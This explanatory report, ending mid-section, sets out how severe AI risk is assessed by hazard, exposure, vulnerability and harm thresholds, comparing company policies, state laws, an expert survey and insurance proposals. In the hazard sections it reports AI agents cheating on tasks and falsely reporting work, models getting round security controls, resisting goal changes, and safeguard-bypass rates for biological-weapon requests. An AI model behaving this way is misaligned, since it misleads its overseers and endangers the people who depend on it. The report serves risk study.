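# Assessing severe AI risk by scale of harm, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

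## The parts of a risk and where the terms come from

Severe AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, the failure of essential services or enormous financial loss. Assessors approach it in two main ways. Some check an AI system against a list of named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others divide a risk into parts and ask what the system contributes to the danger, which people and organisations it could reach, how badly the danger would hurt them and how well they could respond. Disaster-relief agencies and climate scientists developed the terms for these parts from the 1970s onwards for earthquakes, floods and storms, and researchers began applying them to AI in the early 2020s.

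### Harm, likelihood and the other parts

Safety engineers measure a risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard behind many product-safety rules, and applies it to AI. Harm means damage to health, property, money or rights. Likelihood is the chance that the damage occurs within a stated period. The figure means little without the period, since a one-in-a-hundred chance per year calls for very different precautions than the same chance per century.

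A chemical plant that stores toxic gas illustrates the remaining terms. The gas is the hazard, a source of potential harm even when none is leaking. Exposure covers the people, buildings and systems that the gas could reach, such as workers on the site and families living nearby. Vulnerability is how badly the gas would harm them if it reached them. Two workers in the same gas cloud have the same exposure, but the one without a mask is more vulnerable. Capacity to cope is the ability to respond and recover, which here depends on evacuation plans, trained fire crews and available hospital beds.

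Each part of a risk can be reduced in its own way. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, note that the operator of a chemical plant can lower the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from populated areas (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). One part can also change while the others stay the same. If a town grows up around the plant, the risk rises even though nothing at the plant has changed. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), make a similar point about an explosion at a plant in a densely populated area.

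Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack the computer networks of hospitals. The hazard is the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. The exposure consists of the hospitals whose systems the group can reach, directly or through a supplier, and their patients. A hospital is more vulnerable if it runs outdated software, or if its staff cannot prescribe drugs once the electronic records go down. Its capacity to cope comes from offline backups, paper procedures that staff have practised, and neighbouring hospitals that can take its ambulances. The harm would consist of cancelled operations, deaths from delayed treatment and the cost of repair. The likelihood is the chance that some group with such a tool tries this and succeeds in a given year.

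The model's ability is only one part of that likelihood. Touzet and colleagues criticise published risk estimates because developers measure what a model can do and report only that score, although capabilities are at best a proxy for the hazard. The score leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how use of the tool leads to damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does treat model capabilities as the hazard, but as the first step in a chain. For biological weapons, a model with the relevant capabilities (the hazard) leads to the release of an agent (the event), which causes mass injury and death (the consequence). Chin concedes that the choice of starting point is partly subjective. The chain could as easily begin with the attacker, since the same capabilities also serve medical research, just as a hospital's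 own security staff could use the attackers' model to repair their network. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a separate term, threat, for a hazard that comes with an intent to exploit a vulnerability.

### From disaster relief to climate science

The Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Coordinator (UNDRO) was an early institutional user of this vocabulary. It spent six years in the 1970s developing what it called vulnerability analysis, including a 1977 case study of the Manila area, and in July 1979 brought together scientists and planners to review the results. *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (UNDRO, 1980) is the report of that meeting. The interest in vulnerability was practical, because nobody can stop an earthquake but governments can decide where people build and how strong the buildings are.

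UN bodies later standardised the terms. The UN's disaster-reduction secretariat, UNISDR (2009), published a terminology with entries for hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity. A UN working group of government experts revised the definitions in 2016, and the General Assembly adopted the group's report on 2 February 2017. The group described disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. It also distinguished a hazard from a hazardous event, which is a hazard occurring at a particular place and time. In this sense, the gas in the tank is a hazard and the leak is a hazardous event.

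Two definitions in the 2016 text fit AI badly. It defines exposure by geography, as the situation of people and assets in "hazard-prone areas". An attack over a network has no such area, so writers on AI have to define exposure by connection or dependence rather than location. The working group also excluded armed conflict and social unrest from its definition of hazard because other bodies of law deal with them, but some of the gravest AI scenarios involve them.

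Climate science took the division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability from disaster research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, built its 2012 special report on extreme events around these three terms. Its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013–14 then moved from assessing "climate vulnerability" to assessing "climate risk", a change highlighted in *The assessment of climate risk to support adaptation and build resilience* (Pirani and Coppola, 2021). Because the panel's working groups had used "risk" to mean different things, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) wrote guidance for its authors, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*.

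In that guidance, climate risk results from hazards interacting with the exposure and vulnerability of people or ecosystems, and all three can change over time. Reisinger and colleagues tell authors not to write that "flood risk" has risen if they have studied only how often rivers flood. Damage can fall even as floods become more frequent if people move away or build better defences. Touzet and colleagues' complaint about capability scores follows the same reasoning. A more capable AI model is a larger hazard, but whether the risk has grown also depends on exposure and vulnerability. Reisinger and colleagues add that the three-part scheme does not generally suit risks that arise from the response to climate change, such as a policy that fails or backfires, because a climatic hazard may play no direct role in them. Writers on AI seldom repeat this limit.

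### Into writing on AI

The terms reached AI by more than one route. In a 2022 paper on risks to humanity's long-term future, Hendrycks and Mazeika presented hazard, exposure and vulnerability as general risk analysis, proven across dozens of industries, alongside ideas from systems safety. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the terms to sort 16 assessment frameworks that governments, companies and non-profit groups had published by November 2022. They classified 14 of the 16 as covering all three, and a tool from the state of Pennsylvania as covering only vulnerability. Xia and colleagues applied these labels themselves, so the count shows that assessors were already considering all three parts, though the frameworks may have used different terms. Most of the frameworks dealt with ordinary uses of AI rather than catastrophes,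 and fairness and privacy were prominent concerns.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explicitly adapts the IPCC model from climate science to discrimination and other violations of rights. Vulnerability includes attributes such as ethnicity, economic conditions and education that leave some people more open to harm from an AI system. The fourth determinant is response, meaning measures that counteract the hazard. Likelihood depends on the balance between what drives the hazard and what drives the response, while severity depends on the intensity of the hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is.

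Chin and Touzet and colleagues, by contrast, take their basic definitions from engineering and management standards. Those standards and disaster planning both define a hazard as a source of potential harm, but an engineer traces how a particular system fails, while a disaster planner starts from the population that the failure would reach.

### Where the terms clash

"Vulnerability" is the most confusing term, because in cybersecurity it means a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. A hospital could repair every known flaw in its network and still be highly vulnerable in the disaster planner's sense, if its wards cannot function for a day without computers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists conducted in late 2025, uses both meanings. One of the 24 risks it lists is called "AI security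 vulnerabilities" for short, and the specialists also rated how vulnerable various groups were to that risk.

In the same survey, Saeri and colleagues define an actor's vulnerability as its exposure together with its sensitivity. Exposure is how far the actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems, and sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the hazard materialised. A high vulnerability rating may therefore reflect heavy dependence on AI, high sensitivity or both. A hospital that uses no AI would count as barely exposed under this definition, although criminals could still use AI to attack it.

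Other schemes divide risk differently. The INFORM Risk Index, a humanitarian index launched in 2014 and outlined in *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025), combines hazard and exposure in one dimension and treats vulnerability and lack of coping capacity as two separate dimensions. Reisinger and colleagues list early-warning systems under vulnerability, although under the UN definitions they could count as capacity. None of these choices is wrong, but readers cannot compare vulnerability scores from different schemes until they know what each score includes.

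"Hazard" has a different meaning in AI incident reporting than in disaster planning. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. If hospital staff stop an AI-assisted attack before any patient is harmed, the episode is an AI hazard in OECD terms, but a disaster planner would call it a hazardous event and use "hazard" for the attackers' tool. Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards, which blurs the distinction. Their term "AI disaster" does follow UN usage, meaning a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

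Even the boundary between hazard and incident is unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses as well as events that caused harm.

ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be good or bad. Chin adopts that wording. Touzet and colleagues reject it for advanced AI because it centres on an organisation's own objectives, while much of the danger from AI falls on people outside the company that builds it.

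### Parts and categories

An assessor can use a category such as "cyber risk" to decide which specialists to consult, but not to judge how large the risk is. Two attacks with the same AI tool belong to the same category even if one hits hospitals with tested backups and the other hits hospitals with none. Describing the risk by its parts distinguishes the two cases, but requires information about the hospitals as well as the model.

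Categories also overlap, and a single category can cover very different things. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits two of their categories, "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The first category covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf tool.

Most assessors mix the two methods. Saeri and colleagues start with 24 categories, then ask about severity and vulnerability within each. Chin starts with six categories, from chemical and biological weapons to gradual loss of control, and describes each along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it spills over to third parties. These dimensions describe how a harm comes about more than how large it would be, and they are not the same as hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

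### Why past frequencies give little help

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are few cases of severe AI harm to count, and none of the worst outcomes. Reisinger and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with singular climate events, for which they expect that authors can seldom give a numerical probability. The absence of past catastrophes is also only weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening each year, independently of other years, a decade would still pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. For an existential catastrophe, which would permanently curtail humanity's prospects, there can be no record of repeated cases to learn from.

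The cases that do exist come from a changing process. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects fraudulent emails. A simple statistical model treats each attack as an independent draw from the same distribution, but attackers learn from their failures, so the model will understate the chance of an eventual breach. Developers also replace AI models frequently, and a model's behaviour in a laboratory may not match its behaviour among real users. Where AI worsens an existing danger, good data may be missing even for the danger without AI, which leaves no firm baseline for measuring the increase.

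Records of smaller incidents are incomplete as well. According to a summary of a February 2026 OECD report by the Ukrainian academic repository NRAT, much of the information is confidential, and court rulings and news reports give only a partial view. The dispute over near misses adds to the problem, because two databases with different definitions will produce different frequencies from the same events.

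The shortage is worse for some risks than for others. Saeri and colleagues observe that precedents can partly anchor estimates for cybercrime, but that estimates for AI systems with misaligned goals, or for extreme concentrations of power, are especially hard to calibrate because they lack historical base rates. Some parts of a risk can also be measured before any disaster. A health ministry can count the hospitals that run a given program and time how long they take to restore their records in a drill, but it still has to judge whether attackers will choose those hospitals. Touzet and colleagues recommend filling such gaps by questioning experts in a structured way and treating their answers as degrees of belief to revise as test results and incident reports come in.

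## How the scale of harm is measured

To estimate the chance of a severe AI harm, one must first decide how much harm counts as severe. A harm threshold is the amount of harm above which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic in a given framework. Some frameworks have one threshold, while others have a harm scale, which sorts outcomes into several named levels.

Whoever sets a threshold chooses a unit, usually deaths, injuries or money, and a cut-off, such as 50 deaths. They may also set a time limit within which the harm must occur, or require all of it to come from a single incident. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack hospitals, causing 30 deaths in one attack and 30 more in another a year later. These attacks meet a threshold of 50 deaths only if harm from separate incidents is added together and any time limit is long enough to include both.

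### Current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The definition doesn't specify a period over which to count harm or require that the harm come from a single incident.

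California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a much lower threshold. The text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model acted in one of a few listed ways. The number of people was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so legislators halved that figure but kept the $1 billion.

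The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same figures and single-incident rule, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the amendment brought the law closer to California's. Another section of the act excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in share prices caused by an AI system would not reach the threshold by itself.

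The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, used a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

| Source | Term | People | Money | Period | Single incident required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None | No |
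| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | None | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | None | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion of financial loss | Five years, 2025–2030 | Not specified |

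The word "catastrophic" therefore covers anything from 51 serious injuries to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe even higher, at about 800 million deaths, which helps explain why its participants gave far lower probabilities.

The money columns also measure different things. If a cloud-computing provider fails for a week, businesses lose a lot of trade, which OpenAI counts as economic damage, but the failure may destroy little property.

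The single-incident rule matters most for harms that build up gradually. If an AI system stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in unrelated thefts, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. If one flaw in shared software had made all the thefts possible, a lawyer could argue that they formed one incident. Neither law's definitions make clear where an incident begins and ends.

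The survey's organisers also did not make clear whether to add up losses over five years or picture the worst single event when they asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a given risk in that period. The choice makes a large difference for financial losses. A risk that costs $10 billion a year would cost $50 billion over five years, which falls between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion.

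### Dollars per death

The frameworks' thresholds imply very different ratios of money to deaths. If OpenAI's wording means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, its ratio is $100 million per death. The state laws' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion give $20 million per death, and the survey's one million deaths and $100 billion give $100,000, a thousandth of OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's figure is the least certain because its wording is vague. The figure falls to $40 million if the wording is read as 5,000 deaths and $200 billion, and rises to $250 million if it is read as 2,000 deaths and $500 billion. OpenAI and the two states count serious injuries as well as deaths, so their figures are dollars per person killed or seriously injured.

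Either deaths or monetary losses alone can meet a harm threshold, so the threshold needs no exchange rate between them, and these ratios are not values that anyone has placed on a life. A government does need such a rate when it weighs the cost of a safety rule against the lives the rule would save. In California, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test. If the law added the two together at $20 million per death, the same incident would count as $1.7 billion, well above the threshold.

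The ratio does show which trigger is easier to reach. A $100 billion loss within five years is far easier to imagine than a million deaths, so a high probability of "catastrophic" harm in the survey does not mean that the experts expected mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify, and that different experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

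The same event can also meet one threshold but not another. The examples below assume a single incident to which an AI model materially contributed in one of the ways listed in the state laws.

| Hypothetical event | OpenAI: severe | California and New York: catastrophic | Survey: catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on hospitals kills 60 patients and destroys $300 million of property | No | Yes | No |
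| An engineered pathogen kills 5,000 people and costs $5 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cyberattack destroys $150 billion of property and kills nobody | No, if the threshold is $200 billion | Yes | Yes |

Under the state laws, a large sum counts only if the model engaged in a listed kind of conduct. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but copyright infringement is not listed.

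### Why these numbers?

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that developers have not justified their cut-offs. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of catastrophe, and OpenAI later adopted much the same amounts. Kasirzadeh asks why Anthropic chose thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000, and warns that a company could argue for a higher number to place its own system in a lower risk class, and that countries with different numbers could come into conflict. Kasirzadeh proposes that international working groups, including ethicists and economists, justify the thresholds and decide how often to review them.

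The halving of California's figure suggests that cut-offs are partly the result of negotiation. Still, even an arbitrary cut-off is easier to apply if it is precise. Outsiders can check whether an incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, but they could disagree over whether 1,800 deaths count as "thousands".

Kasirzadeh also objects to how the definition limits which harms count. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only devastation that an AI model "directly caused" and that would not have happened without it. This could miss cases where several models each stay below the threshold but together exceed it, or where a model contributes to a war or an infrastructure failure through a long chain of other causes. The state laws require only a material contribution, so they cover more indirect cases, but their single-incident rule still excludes harm that accumulates across many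 separate events.

### Harms that resist counting

Damage to democracy has no natural unit of measurement. Under OpenAI's definition, an AI-assisted campaign that ended free elections in a country would count as severe only because of the deaths, injuries or economic damage that followed. The state laws would not cover the loss of elections either. They include "intangible property", but that means assets without physical form, such as software or patents, not political rights.

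Saeri and colleagues tried to include such losses. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey's website, describes the five levels in words or numbers for ten areas of harm. The areas include infrastructure, the environment, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, as well as deaths and money. The three areas below show how the levels correspond across different kinds of harm.

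| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
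| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Some of the pairings are hard to defend. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a loss that may be as small as $100 million. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. Authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can remove, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The researchers drew on existing harm frameworks and tested the scale on six experts, but they suggest that building agreement on the levels would require a separate study.

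Even the numerical columns are inconsistent with each other. At the severe level, deaths range from about a hundred to a million, a factor of ten thousand, while financial losses range over a factor of only a hundred. The scale also describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but its figure for that level, $100 billion, is well under one per cent of a year's output in the United States.

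Under the scale's instructions, experts rate an event that causes several types of harm by the highest level that any of them reaches. They therefore do not have to convert harms such as a stolen election into dollars, but the rating does not add harms together. An attack that causes substantial harm in all ten areas receives the same rating as one that causes it in a single area.

### The open-ended top level

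The top level of the scale has no upper limit. It covers outcomes from just over one million deaths to human extinction, and monetary losses from $100 billion to beyond $10 trillion. Outcomes of very different sizes can therefore get the same rating.

One risk might have a 10 per cent chance of killing two million people, while another has a 9 per cent chance of killing two million and a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Both have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, so an expert who divided the remaining 90 per cent in the same way among the lower levels would rate them identically. But the expected number of deaths is 200,000 for the first and about 80 million for the second, or about 400 times as many.

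Saeri and colleagues number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and report the mean for each risk. This treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, although the first can represent billions of deaths and the second a few injuries. The mean is useful for ranking risks by general level of concern, but it cannot be converted into an expected number of deaths or dollars lost.

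More levels at the top of the scale would keep some of this information. The scale could have separate levels for one million, ten million, a hundred million and a billion deaths, and another for extinction. But experts would then have to divide a small and already doubtful probability among outcomes that have never happened.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

To decide when a developer should stop, a company or government needs an intolerable-risk threshold as well as a harm threshold. An intolerable-risk threshold is the point at which it will not accept a risk unless someone reduces it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to set such thresholds for their most advanced models, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would also define thresholds.

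*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to set a threshold for intolerable risk. A compute threshold depends on the amount of computation used to train the model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen. A risk threshold depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. A risk threshold comes closest to what people care about, but estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a broad range instead of a clear line. Capabilities are easier to test, but a company that chooses a capability threshold is still deciding how much risk to accept, without stating the amount.

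Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates. If a developer considers a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster intolerable, and its estimates could be ten times too low, it should act at an estimate of 0.1 per cent. They also advise developers to compare each model with a base case, such as what an attacker could do without it, to distinguish a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. They say they want "good, not perfect" thresholds, set before a disaster happens.

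Raman and colleagues disagree with most developers about which harms to include. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use. After consultations, they added large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and unwelcome changes in social norms, arguing that the cumulative effects of AI in important services may be more likely than a single spectacular attack. The wider scope includes harms that the state laws' single-incident rule excludes, but it again raises the problem of how to measure them. Raman and colleagues do not offer a standard severity scale.

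The survey's website also applies a numerical limit. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which is about 2 per cent a year if spread evenly. Whether a risk exceeds this limit depends heavily on how much harm counts as catastrophic. If the organisers had kept $10 billion as the start of the catastrophic level, some risks would have passed that level already, and their probability would have been close to 100 per cent even though the danger was the same. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

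### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers, too, lack past cases of severe AI harm to work from. Sellers reports that Anthropic, in its filing for its stock-market listing, warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies missing data on the frequency and size of losses as an obstacle to pricing. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation safety. Such a database would help insurers price common failures, but it could not provide data on an unprecedented catastrophe.

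Other proposals would make developers pay in advance. Trout (2024) suggests compulsory disaster insurance for developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computation. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on a government agency's estimates of how bad various disasters would be. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest in return for bearing losses if a disaster occurs. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay a higher rate. Both schemes require estimates of the losses from events that have never happened.

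Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model to show what such an estimate requires. The total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss. One disaster every 50 years at an average of $200 billion would come to $4 billion a year. But nobody can estimate either number for a type of disaster that nobody has thought of.

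Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In their proposed method, one team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating this process moves more catastrophes into the imagined group, but the price of those still unimagined remains unknown.

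The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In their August 2026 essay *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose copying for AI the annual "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017, and at least 90 per cent of relevant insurers respond.

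The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses above $240 billion, which would exceed OpenAI's financial threshold if that threshold starts at $200 billion. Insurers can therefore estimate the losses from a disaster of that size without having seen one.

An AI catastrophe might be much larger than these scenarios, perhaps global, and one disaster could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept this concern but reply that a biological weapon or a cyberattack causes many of the same kinds of loss whether or not AI was involved, so existing methods would still be useful. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market.

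The federal government pays most of that market's losses above a certain level, so the market's existence does not prove that private insurers could bear an extreme AI risk alone. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible scenarios. The terrorism exercise cannot do this in its present form, because insurers estimate the cost of an attack that the Treasury tells them to assume, not its probability. An AI version would also need the probability estimates proposed in the 2025 paper. Because the losses come from insurance claims, the exercise would count the destruction of a data centre but leave out harms such as a stolen election.

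## Hazard: what the AI system contributes

A harm threshold describes an outcome, such as thousands of deaths, but not how an AI model could help cause it. The model's contribution is the hazard. Writers on AI use "hazard" for three things: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what its developers and users give it access to.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists sources of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Among these, it distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the opportunities its surroundings give it, such as access to tools).

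| Risk source | Examples in the code | In the case of the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hacking, help with making weapons, long-term planning | The model can find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it |
| Propensities | A tendency to deceive, unreliable performance, resistance to having its goals changed | A model that the hospital itself uses gets round security controls to finish its tasks |
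| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power, little human oversight | The model can run programs and connect to the internet without a person approving each step |

The code counts the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. A model that could operate a hospital's network cannot affect it until someone gives the model access. A developer can often grant or withdraw access in minutes, whereas changing a capability or a propensity usually takes further training.

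A criminal who directs the model supplies the harmful intention, so the model's capabilities and its tendency to refuse harmful requests matter most. The model's tendencies matter much more when it causes harm that nobody intended.

The code's list of affordances also includes "other" risk sources outside the AI system, such as the number of users, the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model, and the vulnerability of particular groups. In the scheme from disaster research, these belong under likelihood, exposure or vulnerability. An assessor who entered the whole list under hazard and then assessed exposure separately would count the users twice.

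Testers usually measure a propensity as a rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. In a report from November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. That rate does not measure how dangerous the cheating is. Cheating on a programming exercise harms almost nobody, but an agent that falsely reports that it has backed up a hospital's records could leave the hospital with nothing to restore after an attack.

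Gray Swan also measures how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to get round them. In its tests of requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt had a 6.2 per cent chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account after the first few. Still, the figure for one attempt understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. It also measures only whether the safeguards fail, not how much help the attacker then gets, which depends on the model's capabilities.

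### From a route to harm to a test

To measure a dangerous capability, an assessor first describes the chain of steps that leads from the model to the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a biological attack with five stages, all of which must succeed: having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

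The assessor then looks for the stage that stops most people who try. Suppose a group has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of four stages but only a 2 per cent chance of completing the fifth. Its chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.3 per cent. A model that made one of the easy stages certain would raise this to only about 1.5 per cent, but a model that raised the hard stage from 2 to 20 per cent would raise it to 13 per cent. A test of the easy stage could therefore produce an alarming score for a model that adds little danger. The hard stage also differs from person to person, since a trained biologist and a novice get stuck at different stages.

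Testers may give the model exam questions or watch whether people can complete a harmless laboratory task with its help. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, that such a test gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because testers may not draw out everything it can do. They also warn that models have "jagged" abilities. A model might fail at simple tasks and do very well at a hard one, so an average score could hide the ability that matters.

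The last step is to compare the result with what people can do without the model. If 25 of 100 volunteers complete the task with the model and 10 of 100 complete it with only an internet search, the model has added 15 percentage points, a difference assessors call uplift. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

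They also point out that nobody has settled what "without the model" means. The comparison could be with a world without AI, with the company's own earlier models or with its competitors' models. Suppose a company compares each model with the one before and will not release any that adds more than 3 percentage points. Five releases that each add 2 points would all pass, although together they add 10. Comparison with competitors creates a similar problem, since each company could excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects of others.

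OpenAI avoids this drift in its biological and chemical thresholds by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

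The High threshold is mainly about how many people could cause a known kind of harm, while the first route to Critical is about making a worse kind possible. The second route to Critical depends partly on an affordance, access to laboratory equipment, so a "capability" threshold can depend on more than capabilities.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. It treated GPT-5, released in 2025, as a High model. According to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running programs that monitor its use in real time, and acting against the accounts of people who misuse it.

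### What a capability threshold leaves out

Capability thresholds are now common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and lists these thresholds as a shared element. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

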